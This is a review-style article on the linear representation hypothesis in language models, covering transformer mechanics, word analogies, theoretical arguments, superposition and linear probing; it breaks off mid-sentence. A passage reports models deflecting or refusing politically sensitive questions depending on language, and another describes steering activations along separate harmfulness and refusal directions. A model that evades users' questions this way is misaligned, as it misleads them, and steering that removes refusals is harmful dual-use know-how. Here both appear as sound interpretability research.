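# Linear representations of concepts in language models: how probes locate them and what interventions cost

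## How a language model can store a concept as a direction

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word. To get from the text to these probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many human concepts, such as a word's gender, the sentiment of a film review or the political leaning of a passage, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts in this way.

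People can use such a direction to read a model's activations or to alter the model, and only altering it can damage it. Reading means copying the activations out during a run and applying a formula to the copy. This leaves the model's calculations unchanged, so it cannot lower performance. People can alter the model by changing its activations while it writes or by retraining its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training). The model then computes something different, and its general ability may suffer.

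### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The senator promised to lower" becomes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model of the common LLaMA design with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. At this stage, the vector for "lower" is the same as it would be in "the lower shelf", because the model has not yet taken the neighbouring words into account.

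Each position in the sentence has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer computes two results and adds them to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with ℓ as the number of the layer:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. A head at "lower" can give weight to "senator" and "promised", take some of the information in their vectors, and add it to the vector at "lower". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that each head does two separable jobs, selecting which positions to copy from and determining what to copy. Heads cannot use information from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text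 so far, which is why many experiments take their activations from there.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, typically one that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, which the layer multiplies by the activation and adds to the stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, so a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers would have about 16,000 neurons per layer.

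After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at "lower" and compares it with each vector in the unembedding matrix, which has one for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. "Taxes" should get a high probability and "senator" a low one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

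*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that every component adds to the stream, so the score for "taxes" is a sum of contributions from individual heads and feed-forward layers, if we ignore the rescaling. This makes it at least plausible that concepts are also stored in the stream as separate vectors that add up.

### Projection, and what makes a concept a direction

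The comparison in the last step is a dot product: multiply two vectors number by number and add the results. Shrink the residual stream to three numbers, h = (2, 1, 2), and take a second vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of v is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. A vector of length 1 is a unit vector, and it serves only to mark a direction. Then

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0

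Because v has length 1, this number is also the projection of h onto v, which is how far h extends in the direction of v. We can use it to split h into two parts. The part along v is 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 2), is perpendicular to v because its dot product with v is zero. Changing the third number in h would not change the projection, because the third number in v is 0.

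A model stores a concept as a direction if the projection of its activations onto some vector v is high for inputs that have the concept, low for inputs that lack it, and in between for doubtful cases. An activation has a projection on every direction, so it can represent several concepts at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and potentially along one for "Matterhorn" too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept that is present. In the version in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), the length of each vector represents the strength of its concept, and the model has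 far more concept directions than dimensions but uses only a small fraction of them on any one input.

Storing a concept as a direction differs from the older, more intuitive picture in which one neuron stands for one concept. Reading a single neuron means reading one coordinate, which is the same as projecting onto a direction like (1, 0, 0) in the space of neuron activations. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses two coordinates, and a direction in a real model can use thousands, each with a small weight. Someone who inspected the coordinates one at a time could easily miss the concept.

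There is a further reason not to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Every coordinate would hold a different number, but lengths, angles and projections would stay the same. Rotating the neuron activations, however, would change the output, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A single neuron can therefore at least be a natural unit.

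### King, queen and the first analogy tests

The idea that a concept can be stored as a direction is older than transformers. Earlier, much simpler networks gave each word the same vector in every sentence. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) reported that relations between words in these networks corresponded to roughly constant differences between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". If woman − man is about the same vector as queen − king, that shared difference is a direction for gender.

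Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested the observation with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, a set now known as the Google analogy test. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", one computes biggest − big + small and picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. Only an exact match counts as correct. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, trained word vectors of 300 numbers on 42 billion tokens and got 75.0% of these questions right.

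That figure depended heavily on which relations the test contained. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noted that over half of the test's questions about meaning concerned one relation, between capitals and their countries. They built a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations, and trained their own GloVe vectors with the original settings. These vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS, so weak vectors cannot explain the drop. Endings such as plurals were fairly easy, but synonyms, parts and wholes, and most word formation (life to lifeless, argue to argument) were harder. With a second kind of word vector, accuracy reached 79% for capitals but stayed at zero for animals and their shelters, such as fox and den. Gladkova and colleagues cautioned that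 a low score may mean either that the vectors lack the relation or that they hold it in a form that subtraction and addition cannot retrieve.

The standard search also excludes the three words in the question when it looks for the nearest vector, a step that Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed those words as answers, and accuracy on the Google test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The usual answer to "man is to king as woman is to…" changed from "queen" to "king". The arithmetic does move the vector towards "queen", since "queen" is the nearest word once "king" is excluded, but the result is still closer to "king".

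### The strong and the weak form

Since the early work, researchers have disagreed about whether all concepts have a direction or only some do. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. A feature here is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change. The choice between the two forms matters more as the term spreads. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which simply assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

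One clear counterexample refutes the strong form as Smith put it, and researchers have since published several. It does less harm to the looser version in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which speaks of "all or the vast majority" of features. The weak form has the opposite trouble. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since its defenders can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and concludes that there is a family of hypotheses here, whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. (A claim about the angle between two concepts, for instance, survives a rotation of the space but not a stretch.)

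Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis for one model, one place inside it, one concept and one set of data, rather than asking whether it is true in general. Naming the concept is harder than it sounds. They point to two studies of "gender", one about word pairs such as king and queen, the other about gender bias in sentences that mention a nurse. A direction found in one study need not be the direction found in the other.

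### Topic, stance and avoidance

Topic and stance are easier to confuse with political concepts than with most others. An editorial that calls for more immigration and one that calls for less have the same topic but opposite stances. Suppose a researcher looks for a left–right direction using left-wing texts that mostly discuss the climate and right-wing texts that mostly discuss guns. A direction for topic would separate the two sets well, but it would not distinguish two texts that take opposite stances on guns.

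Avoidance is a behavior of the model rather than a property of the text. A model may refuse to discuss a subject, change the subject, or answer only in part, even when its activations clearly register the subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found very different responses among models that all detected the same politically sensitive content about China. GLM-Z1 detected the content in both English and Chinese. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 prompts in English, including questions about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models restrict political answers in their developer's home language more through deflection and qualified help than through outright refusal, so counting refusals understates the avoidance.

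The best evidence that a model can represent such things separately comes from a related case, harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Chat software places a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. At the user's last word, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last formatting token they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. One of the models, Llama 3, refused 96% of harmful requests with the formatting tokens and 58.9% without them.

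The grouping alone could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the activations. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer yes. When they pushed along the refusal direction, the models still answered no. If the two directions were the same, both changes would have had the same effect. Harmfulness is neither a topic nor a political stance, so the result does not necessarily apply to ideology, but it does give good reason to doubt any "ideology" direction derived from a model's refusals.

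### Reading, altering and where the cost comes from

The standard tool for reading a concept from a model's activations is the linear probe, a linear formula that researchers fit to recorded activations to predict a label. Fitting the probe does not change the model's weights, and running it does not change the probabilities the model computes for each next word. Acting on the probe's score can still make a product worse. For example, a company that blocks every reply a probe classifies as harmful will sometimes block harmless ones.

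A successful probe is evidence that a concept becomes readable in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues separate these two claims, which papers often conflate. Testing the second requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Such a change can have side effects, because concept directions overlap. Shifting one concept leaves the others untouched only if their directions are perpendicular to its own. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concept directions are rarely perfectly perpendicular, and they can also drift from layer to layer and from language to language. Suppose a second concept in the toy example has the direction w = (0, 1, 0). The projection of h = (2, 1, 2) on w is 1. Adding v to h gives (2.6, 1.8, 2), which raises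 the projection on v from 2 to 3, as intended, but also raises the projection on w from 1 to 1.8. Every later layer then computes with both changes. If w matters for arithmetic or grammar, adding v can make the model worse at it.

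## Theoretical arguments for linear representations

The main theoretical arguments for the linear representation hypothesis start from the model's last step, which is linear by design. In this step, the model compares its final vector with one output vector for each word. If the arguments are correct, this design and the way models learn together give concepts their own directions.

### From log-odds to a direction

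Write h for the final vector after rescaling, and u_king for the vector of "king" in the unembedding matrix. Because softmax raises e to the power of each word's score, dividing the probability of "king" by that of "queen" and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · u_king − h · u_queen = h · (u_king − u_queen)

The log-odds are 0 when the two words are equally likely and positive when "king" is more likely. If h is again (2, 1, 2), with u_king = (1, 0, 1) and u_queen = (0, 1, 1), then the difference u_king − u_queen is (1, −1, 0). The log-odds are therefore 2 − 1 = 1, which makes "king" e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "queen".

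Any two words have such a difference vector, including "king" and "toaster", so the equation alone does not give gender a direction. For that, gender has to affect many contexts in the same way. Suppose that whenever a text is about a woman instead of a man, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by 3, those of "woman" against "man" also rise by 3, and those of the French "roi" against "king" stay the same. Call the resulting change in the final vector δ. Then

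δ · (u_queen − u_king) = 3

δ · (u_woman − u_man) = 3

δ · (u_roi − u_king) = 0

and so on for every other pair of words. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, while δ has only a few thousand numbers, so these equations normally leave room for at most one solution. If the shifts are the same in every context, δ is the same too, and gender has a fixed direction. If the first shift were 3 in stories about royalty but 1 in recipes, δ would differ between the two. Real text is surely not perfectly regular, so the most we should expect is a roughly constant direction for concepts with roughly constant effects.

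Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove a counterpart for the output vectors. Consider only contexts that leave gender open, and suppose that in each of them the log-odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "man" against "woman". Subtracting one from the other gives

h · [(u_king − u_queen) − (u_man − u_woman)] = 0

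for every such context. The two word differences must then be the same, except in parts that none of these contexts can pick up. This would explain the analogy arithmetic of the early word vectors. The condition holds if concepts occur independently of each other in the training data, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is too strict for language in general. Kings may well outnumber queens in the training texts by more than men outnumber women.

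Both arguments assume that the model has learned the right log-odds. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives some support for this, using a simplified model with fixed context vectors. The model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error. Under certain conditions on the data, the differences in score between words that can follow a context converge to the true log-odds in this model.

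### Three senses of "linear"

Researchers have used "linear representation" in different senses, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, differences such as queen − king and woman − man all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the probability of a concept from the model's vector. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others. Someone could find evidence for one sense and wrongly assume the other two.

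At the last layer, measurement follows almost immediately from the subspace sense. If u_queen − u_king is a positive multiple of some direction g, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are that multiple of h · g. The French pair "reine" and "roi" may have a different multiple, but the direction is the same. Park and colleagues note that a trained probe may find a direction other than g. If French texts in the probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. The direction g would not include this correlation because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender.

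Intervention needs a second direction, defined by differences between context vectors. For gender, an example is the difference between the vectors for "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If all such pairs differ along one line, l is the direction of that line, and of δ in the derivation above. Park and colleagues prove that adding more of l to h makes "queen" steadily more likely relative to "king" without changing the probability of "roi" relative to "king". Other concepts are guaranteed to stay unchanged only if they are causally separable from gender, meaning that every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

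Gender therefore has one direction among the output vectors, g, for reading it, and another among the contexts, l, for altering it. For l to work as described, its dot product with g must be positive, and its dot product with the word direction of every causally separable concept must be zero. These conditions do not require l and g to point the same way.

### Why the angles are not fixed

The model's behaviour does not determine the angle between l and g, or between the directions of two concepts. This is a problem for comparing them by the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

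Suppose the word direction for gender is (1, 0), the one for French is (0, 1), and h is (2, 3). The dot products of the two directions with h are 2 and 3. Now suppose we add the second number of each output vector to its first. Gender stays at (1, 0), but French becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. If we also subtract the first number of h from its second, h becomes (2, 1), and the dot products are still 2 and 3. Making these changes to every output vector and every h leaves the probability of each word unchanged in every context.

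We can multiply all output vectors by any invertible matrix A and all final vectors by the transpose of its inverse without changing the model's probabilities. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines to be meaningful.

Their solution is to choose a different way to multiply vectors, the causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. To find it, they assume that learning one concept's value for a word picked at random from the vocabulary says little about a separable concept. Knowing that the word is French, for example, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

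⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Using its inverse evens out the spread. In the example, suppose that the output vectors originally spread equally in both directions. After the change of coordinates, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is now 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so gender and French count as perpendicular again. Σ changes along with the coordinates, and the formula gives the same answer in all of them.

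The causal inner product also links reading a concept with altering it, because multiplying the word direction g by Σ⁻¹ gives the context direction l. This is useful because word pairs are easier to find than sentence pairs that differ in exactly one concept. On their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park and colleagues estimate g by averaging the differences over many word pairs and rescaling the average. They tested 27 concepts, mostly built from the BATS analogy set, in the open model LLaMA-2. According to Lee and colleagues, Park's group found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, among others, but not for the part-whole relation, which was already one of the harder cases for older word vectors.

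*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026) generalises the point about coordinates. A group here is a set of coordinate changes that we agree to treat as changes of description only, so a claim about a representation should stay true under all of them. Parallel differences remain parallel under any invertible linear change, but such a change can alter cosines, and even uniform scaling alters lengths. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which changes they allow, what object they extract, how they extract it and what they claim about it.

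Software stores a linear probe and a steering vector as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. But the two transform differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first number in every activation, we must also double the first number in a steering vector, and halve the first weight in a probe to keep its reading the same. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore requires choosing an inner product, whether or not the researcher mentions it.

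*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts the objection that a trained model has only one set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model. But it argues that these facts concern that particular training run. A broader claim requires showing that the angles stay the same across runs with different random starting points.

### What training might add

The more ambitious part of Jiang and colleagues' theory is that training could favour some coordinates over others even if a model's probabilities don't determine its coordinates. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some concepts, such as whether the ruler is royal, but not others, such as whether the ruler is female. The next word determines them all, because each word corresponds to only one combination of concepts.

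After a context that fixes gender as female, "king" should have essentially zero probability relative to "queen", and after a context that fixes it as male, the reverse should hold. Softmax probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Each word pair is therefore a classification problem in which the difference queen − king must have a large positive dot product with the female context and a large negative one with the male context. Earlier mathematical work showed that gradient descent on such problems converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The same two contexts apply to "woman" and "man", so their difference converges to the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two such differences approaches 1. They also prove that if the context vectors are trained at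 the same time, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the word differences line up with the context differences.

Here linearity comes from the probabilities close to zero and the way gradient descent handles them, and does not depend on matching log-odds. The proofs cover only this part of the training problem, so Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations of the whole problem. They generated random networks of 3 to 7 concepts, drew the probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7, and trained vectors with as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine was 0.97 to 1.00 between word differences for the same concept, and 0.97 to 0.99 between word and context differences. The representations also remained linear when they left out some contexts or used the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent.

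The evidence from a real language model is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues took up to 150 pairs of translated sentences from books for each of four language pairs, computed the average difference between their vectors in LLaMA-2, and compared it with the word directions for the 27 concepts. The French–Spanish sentence direction was closer to the matching word directions than to unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues consider this strong support for the theory. I think that reads too much into the result, since a model could pass the test with a fairly loose alignment. Some of the theory's assumptions also fail for real text, where a word like "bank" does not have a single set of concepts.

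### How many concepts fit

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) traces the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

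A 4,096-dimensional space can hold far more than 4,096 nearly orthogonal directions. Garg and colleagues derive a bound which implies that if we pick about 19,800 directions at random, there is at least an even chance that every pair has a cosine below 0.1 in absolute value, which means an angle between 84 and 96 degrees. If we allow cosines up to 0.15, the number rises to about 7 billion.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose nine concepts are present at strength 1 and we use a dot product to read a tenth, which is absent. The reading should be 0, but each of the nine adds a small overlap. Overlaps between random directions in this space are typically around 0.016 and as often negative as positive, so nine of them usually add up to about 0.05. If all nine were close to 0.1, the reading would be about 0.9 and the absent concept would look present. Superposition therefore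 depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored concepts appear in any one text.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs if every reading must be accurate for every possible combination of up to k concepts out of m. With their construction, which uses random directions, 100,000 concepts can be read with errors below 0.5 using about 4,700 dimensions if at most 5 concepts are present, 19,000 if there can be 10, and 76,000 if there can be 20. Doubling the number of concepts present therefore quadruples the dimensions. Increasing the total number of concepts has a much smaller effect, since about 5,700 dimensions suffice for a million concepts with at most 5 present. These figures guarantee accuracy in the worst case, and a model that tolerates occasional errors could use fewer dimensions.

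Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions can do much better, because the necessary number of dimensions grows at least as fast as (k² / log k) × log(m/k). If the reading doesn't have to be linear, the number only has to grow like k × log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing. Because of this gap, they split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's strength. Linear accessibility means that a dot product can recover each strength. A network could satisfy the first claim but pack its concepts so tightly that only a nonlinear method could read them. Adding a threshold or a simple nonlinear function to a linear probe hardly changes the number of dimensions needed.

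The two claims also involve different vectors. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both concepts perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's storage vector. A model needs low overlap between each probe and the *other* concepts' storage vectors, but the storage vectors themselves can overlap a good deal. Steering by adding the storage vector for "cat" leaves the reading for "happy" unchanged, whereas adding the probe for "cat" lowers it by 1. Garg and colleagues show that the mismatch between probes and storage vectors shrinks when all these vectors have lengths close to 1, but they do not show that trained models meet this condition. Their theorems establish how much a layer could store, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models come close.

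### How far the arguments reach

The proofs by Park and by Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the last layer. In the middle of the network, attention heads and nonlinear neurons lie between the activation and the output, so the log-odds of two words are not a dot product with the activation. Lee and colleagues point out that the experimental evidence comes mostly from other layers. Probing and steering tend to work best in intermediate layers, for example at layer 15 of a 28-layer model in a study of traits such as sycophancy and refusal. The known nonlinear cases come most often from the last layer, where the theory should apply best.

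The argument for linear representations in the earlier layers is informal. A neuron's weighted sum can pick out a linearly accessible concept in one step, while a concept stored in a more complicated way would take more computation. It seems plausible to me that this pushes training toward linear representations, but nobody has proved it, and Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend toward easy retrieval as largely speculative. They also show that measurement and intervention agree at any layer if both use the same vector v, because adding v to h always raises h · v. This is also true of a random vector, so it isn't evidence about how the model behaves.

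Finding that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, and reported that categories form polytopes (flat-sided shapes with a concept at each corner) and that the geometry reflects which concepts include which. Golechha and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same perpendicular directions and polytopes appear "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Evening out the spread of the vectors, as the causal inner product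 does, can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. Agreement between word pairs for the *same* concept is much better evidence, because random differences would not line up. Jiang and colleagues found such agreement in LLaMA-2, though it was far from perfect.

A plain sum of concept vectors also doesn't preserve their order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives the example of the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, which would have the same sum. The paper proposes that models combine each item with its role, such as "actor" with "subject", and add up the combinations. Changing only the subject of a sentence then still moves the activation by a constant vector, so linear probes and analogies continue to work. This structure accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights when fitted to simple sentences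 with a subject, a verb and an object, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

Lee and colleagues require every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and they build this requirement into a two-part definition. A feature is linearly represented if some linear formula predicts it from the activations at that layer with an average error of at most ε over that dataset. The model uses the representation if a specified change to those activations produces the matching change in its output. The first part allows any linear formula, including one that a probe learns from labelled examples, which Park and colleagues' framework does not cover. The tolerance ε is also part of the claim, since a probe with 90% accuracy meets the definition if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05.

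## Probing experiments

Linear probes test whether a linear formula can predict a feature, which is the first part of the definition by Lee and colleagues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio (2016). Fitting a probe is routine, but interpreting a high score is hard, because telltale words in the texts or an accident in how researchers collected them can also produce one.

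### From labelled texts to a layer

Suppose we want to know whether a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector represents the topic of immigration. We collect 6,000 newspaper paragraphs, half about immigration (label 1) and half about other subjects (label 0). We use 4,000 for training, 1,000 as development data for choosing settings, and 1,000 for the final test. The two groups should contain the same mix of newspapers, lengths and stances, because the probe will pick up any difference that predicts the label.

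We then run the model on every paragraph and save the residual stream after each layer. We can take the vector at the last token or average over all tokens, and the choice can matter. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the publication dates of headlines, and their probes did notably better using activations at a full stop added after the headline than at the headline's own last token. Both methods give us 32 tables of activations, one per layer, with one row per paragraph.

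For each layer, we fit a vector of weights w and a constant b. Logistic regression turns the score w · h + b into a probability that the label is 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

It chooses w and b to minimise the following quantity, in the version that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses:

−(average log probability of the correct label) + α × (squared length of w)

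The second term penalises large weights, and we pick its strength α on the development data. Ridge regression is an alternative that fits the labels by least squares, and its solution takes one step:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

Here A is the table of activations, Y is the column of labels, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression also works for quantities such as latitude.

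Accuracy on the training paragraphs is not useful evidence in this example, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can normally fit any labels for 4,000 paragraphs perfectly, even coin flips. We score each probe on the development data, by its accuracy or its AUC, and plot the score against the layer number. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random paragraph about immigration higher than a random paragraph about something else, so guessing gives 0.5. We choose a layer from the plot and run only its probe on the test data, once, because the best of 32 test scores would be partly due to luck.

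*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) fixed its probe layers in a pilot run, before registering the main study. The probe at each chosen layer had to reach a held-out AUC of at least 0.8 and pass other checks. The probe for competitiveness, one of the motives studied, also had to give low scores to negated versions of the texts, which use much the same words but state the opposite.

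No single depth is best for probing every concept. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) predicted a text's genre from Mistral-7B's activations, and their results improved with depth. In older models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, *Deep de Finetti* (2023) recovered topics about equally well from early and late layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how well the input word can be recovered does not change steadily with depth, and warns against assuming that early layers hold words and late layers hold meaning.

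### How much the words give away

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, probed for topic. They ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 open models and recorded the vector at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a flat boundary that completely separated the abstracts of one field from those of the other. They found one for all 15 pairs in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest GPT-2 model, no boundary completely separated a pair, but the boundaries still put 96.7% of the abstracts on the correct side on average. Computer science and electrical engineering were the hardest fields to tell apart.

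This method tests whether a boundary exists for a given set of abstracts, not whether it predicts the topic of new ones. The result is still not trivial, because random labels are very unlikely to be separable when there are clearly more than two points per dimension, and each pair of topics had over 31,000 abstracts in at most 5,120 dimensions. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, too few to rule out trivial separation in the larger models.

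To test whether technical terms made the fields separable, Saglam and colleagues masked the rarer words. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, while the other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50–60%. The topic evidently isn't confined to a few rare terms. But masking rare words leaves the common ones, which fields also use at different rates. Saglam and colleagues also concede that their method can miss a word like "genome" that is frequent in one field and absent from another.

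A word-count baseline is a more direct check. It counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and fits a logistic regression to the result without using the language model. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both this baseline and a constant guess of the most common label. For immigration, words such as "visa", "asylum" and "border" would probably bring the baseline close to the accuracy of a topic probe, so a probe with 95% accuracy might show very little about the model.

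How much activations improve on the words alone depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), single words and word pairs gave an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On sentiment, they gave only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe on activations, because a phrase like "not bad" means something different from its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of mental difficulty and scored 73% using words and 90% using activations. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classified steps of written-out reasoning, words worked slightly better than activations for steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce such steps with stock phrases.

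*Structured but Silent* (2026) gave its probes a harder test by changing the wording of requests. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request calls for with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for word counts. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading words, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probe and 38.6% for word counts. The activations clearly contain information that word counts miss, but the probe's accuracy dropped so much that the wording must often have misled either the probe or the model itself.

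Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score a researcher can get from a simple description of the input, such as its word counts, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. A probe's normalised score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared a classifier given only the text with published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from conversations with Llama-2-Chat, a 2023 model. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and the text classifier was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays in which the "user" was supposed to reveal these attributes, so a probe had almost no room to show anything beyond what was in the text. As Garg notes, this does not prove that the model lacks a representation of the user, and these data cannot settle whether it has one.

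### The mean difference and the fitted probe

Researchers commonly turn labelled activations into a direction either by averaging the activations of the immigration paragraphs and subtracting the average of the other paragraphs, or by using the weights of a fitted probe. The two directions can be quite different even if the activations contain only one concept.

Take activations with just two numbers. They average (1, 0) for paragraphs about immigration and (0, 0) for the rest, so the mean difference is (1, 0) and the topic affects only the first number. Both numbers also contain random noise with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, which means that noise that raises the first number usually raises the second by a similar amount. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the AUC along any direction is

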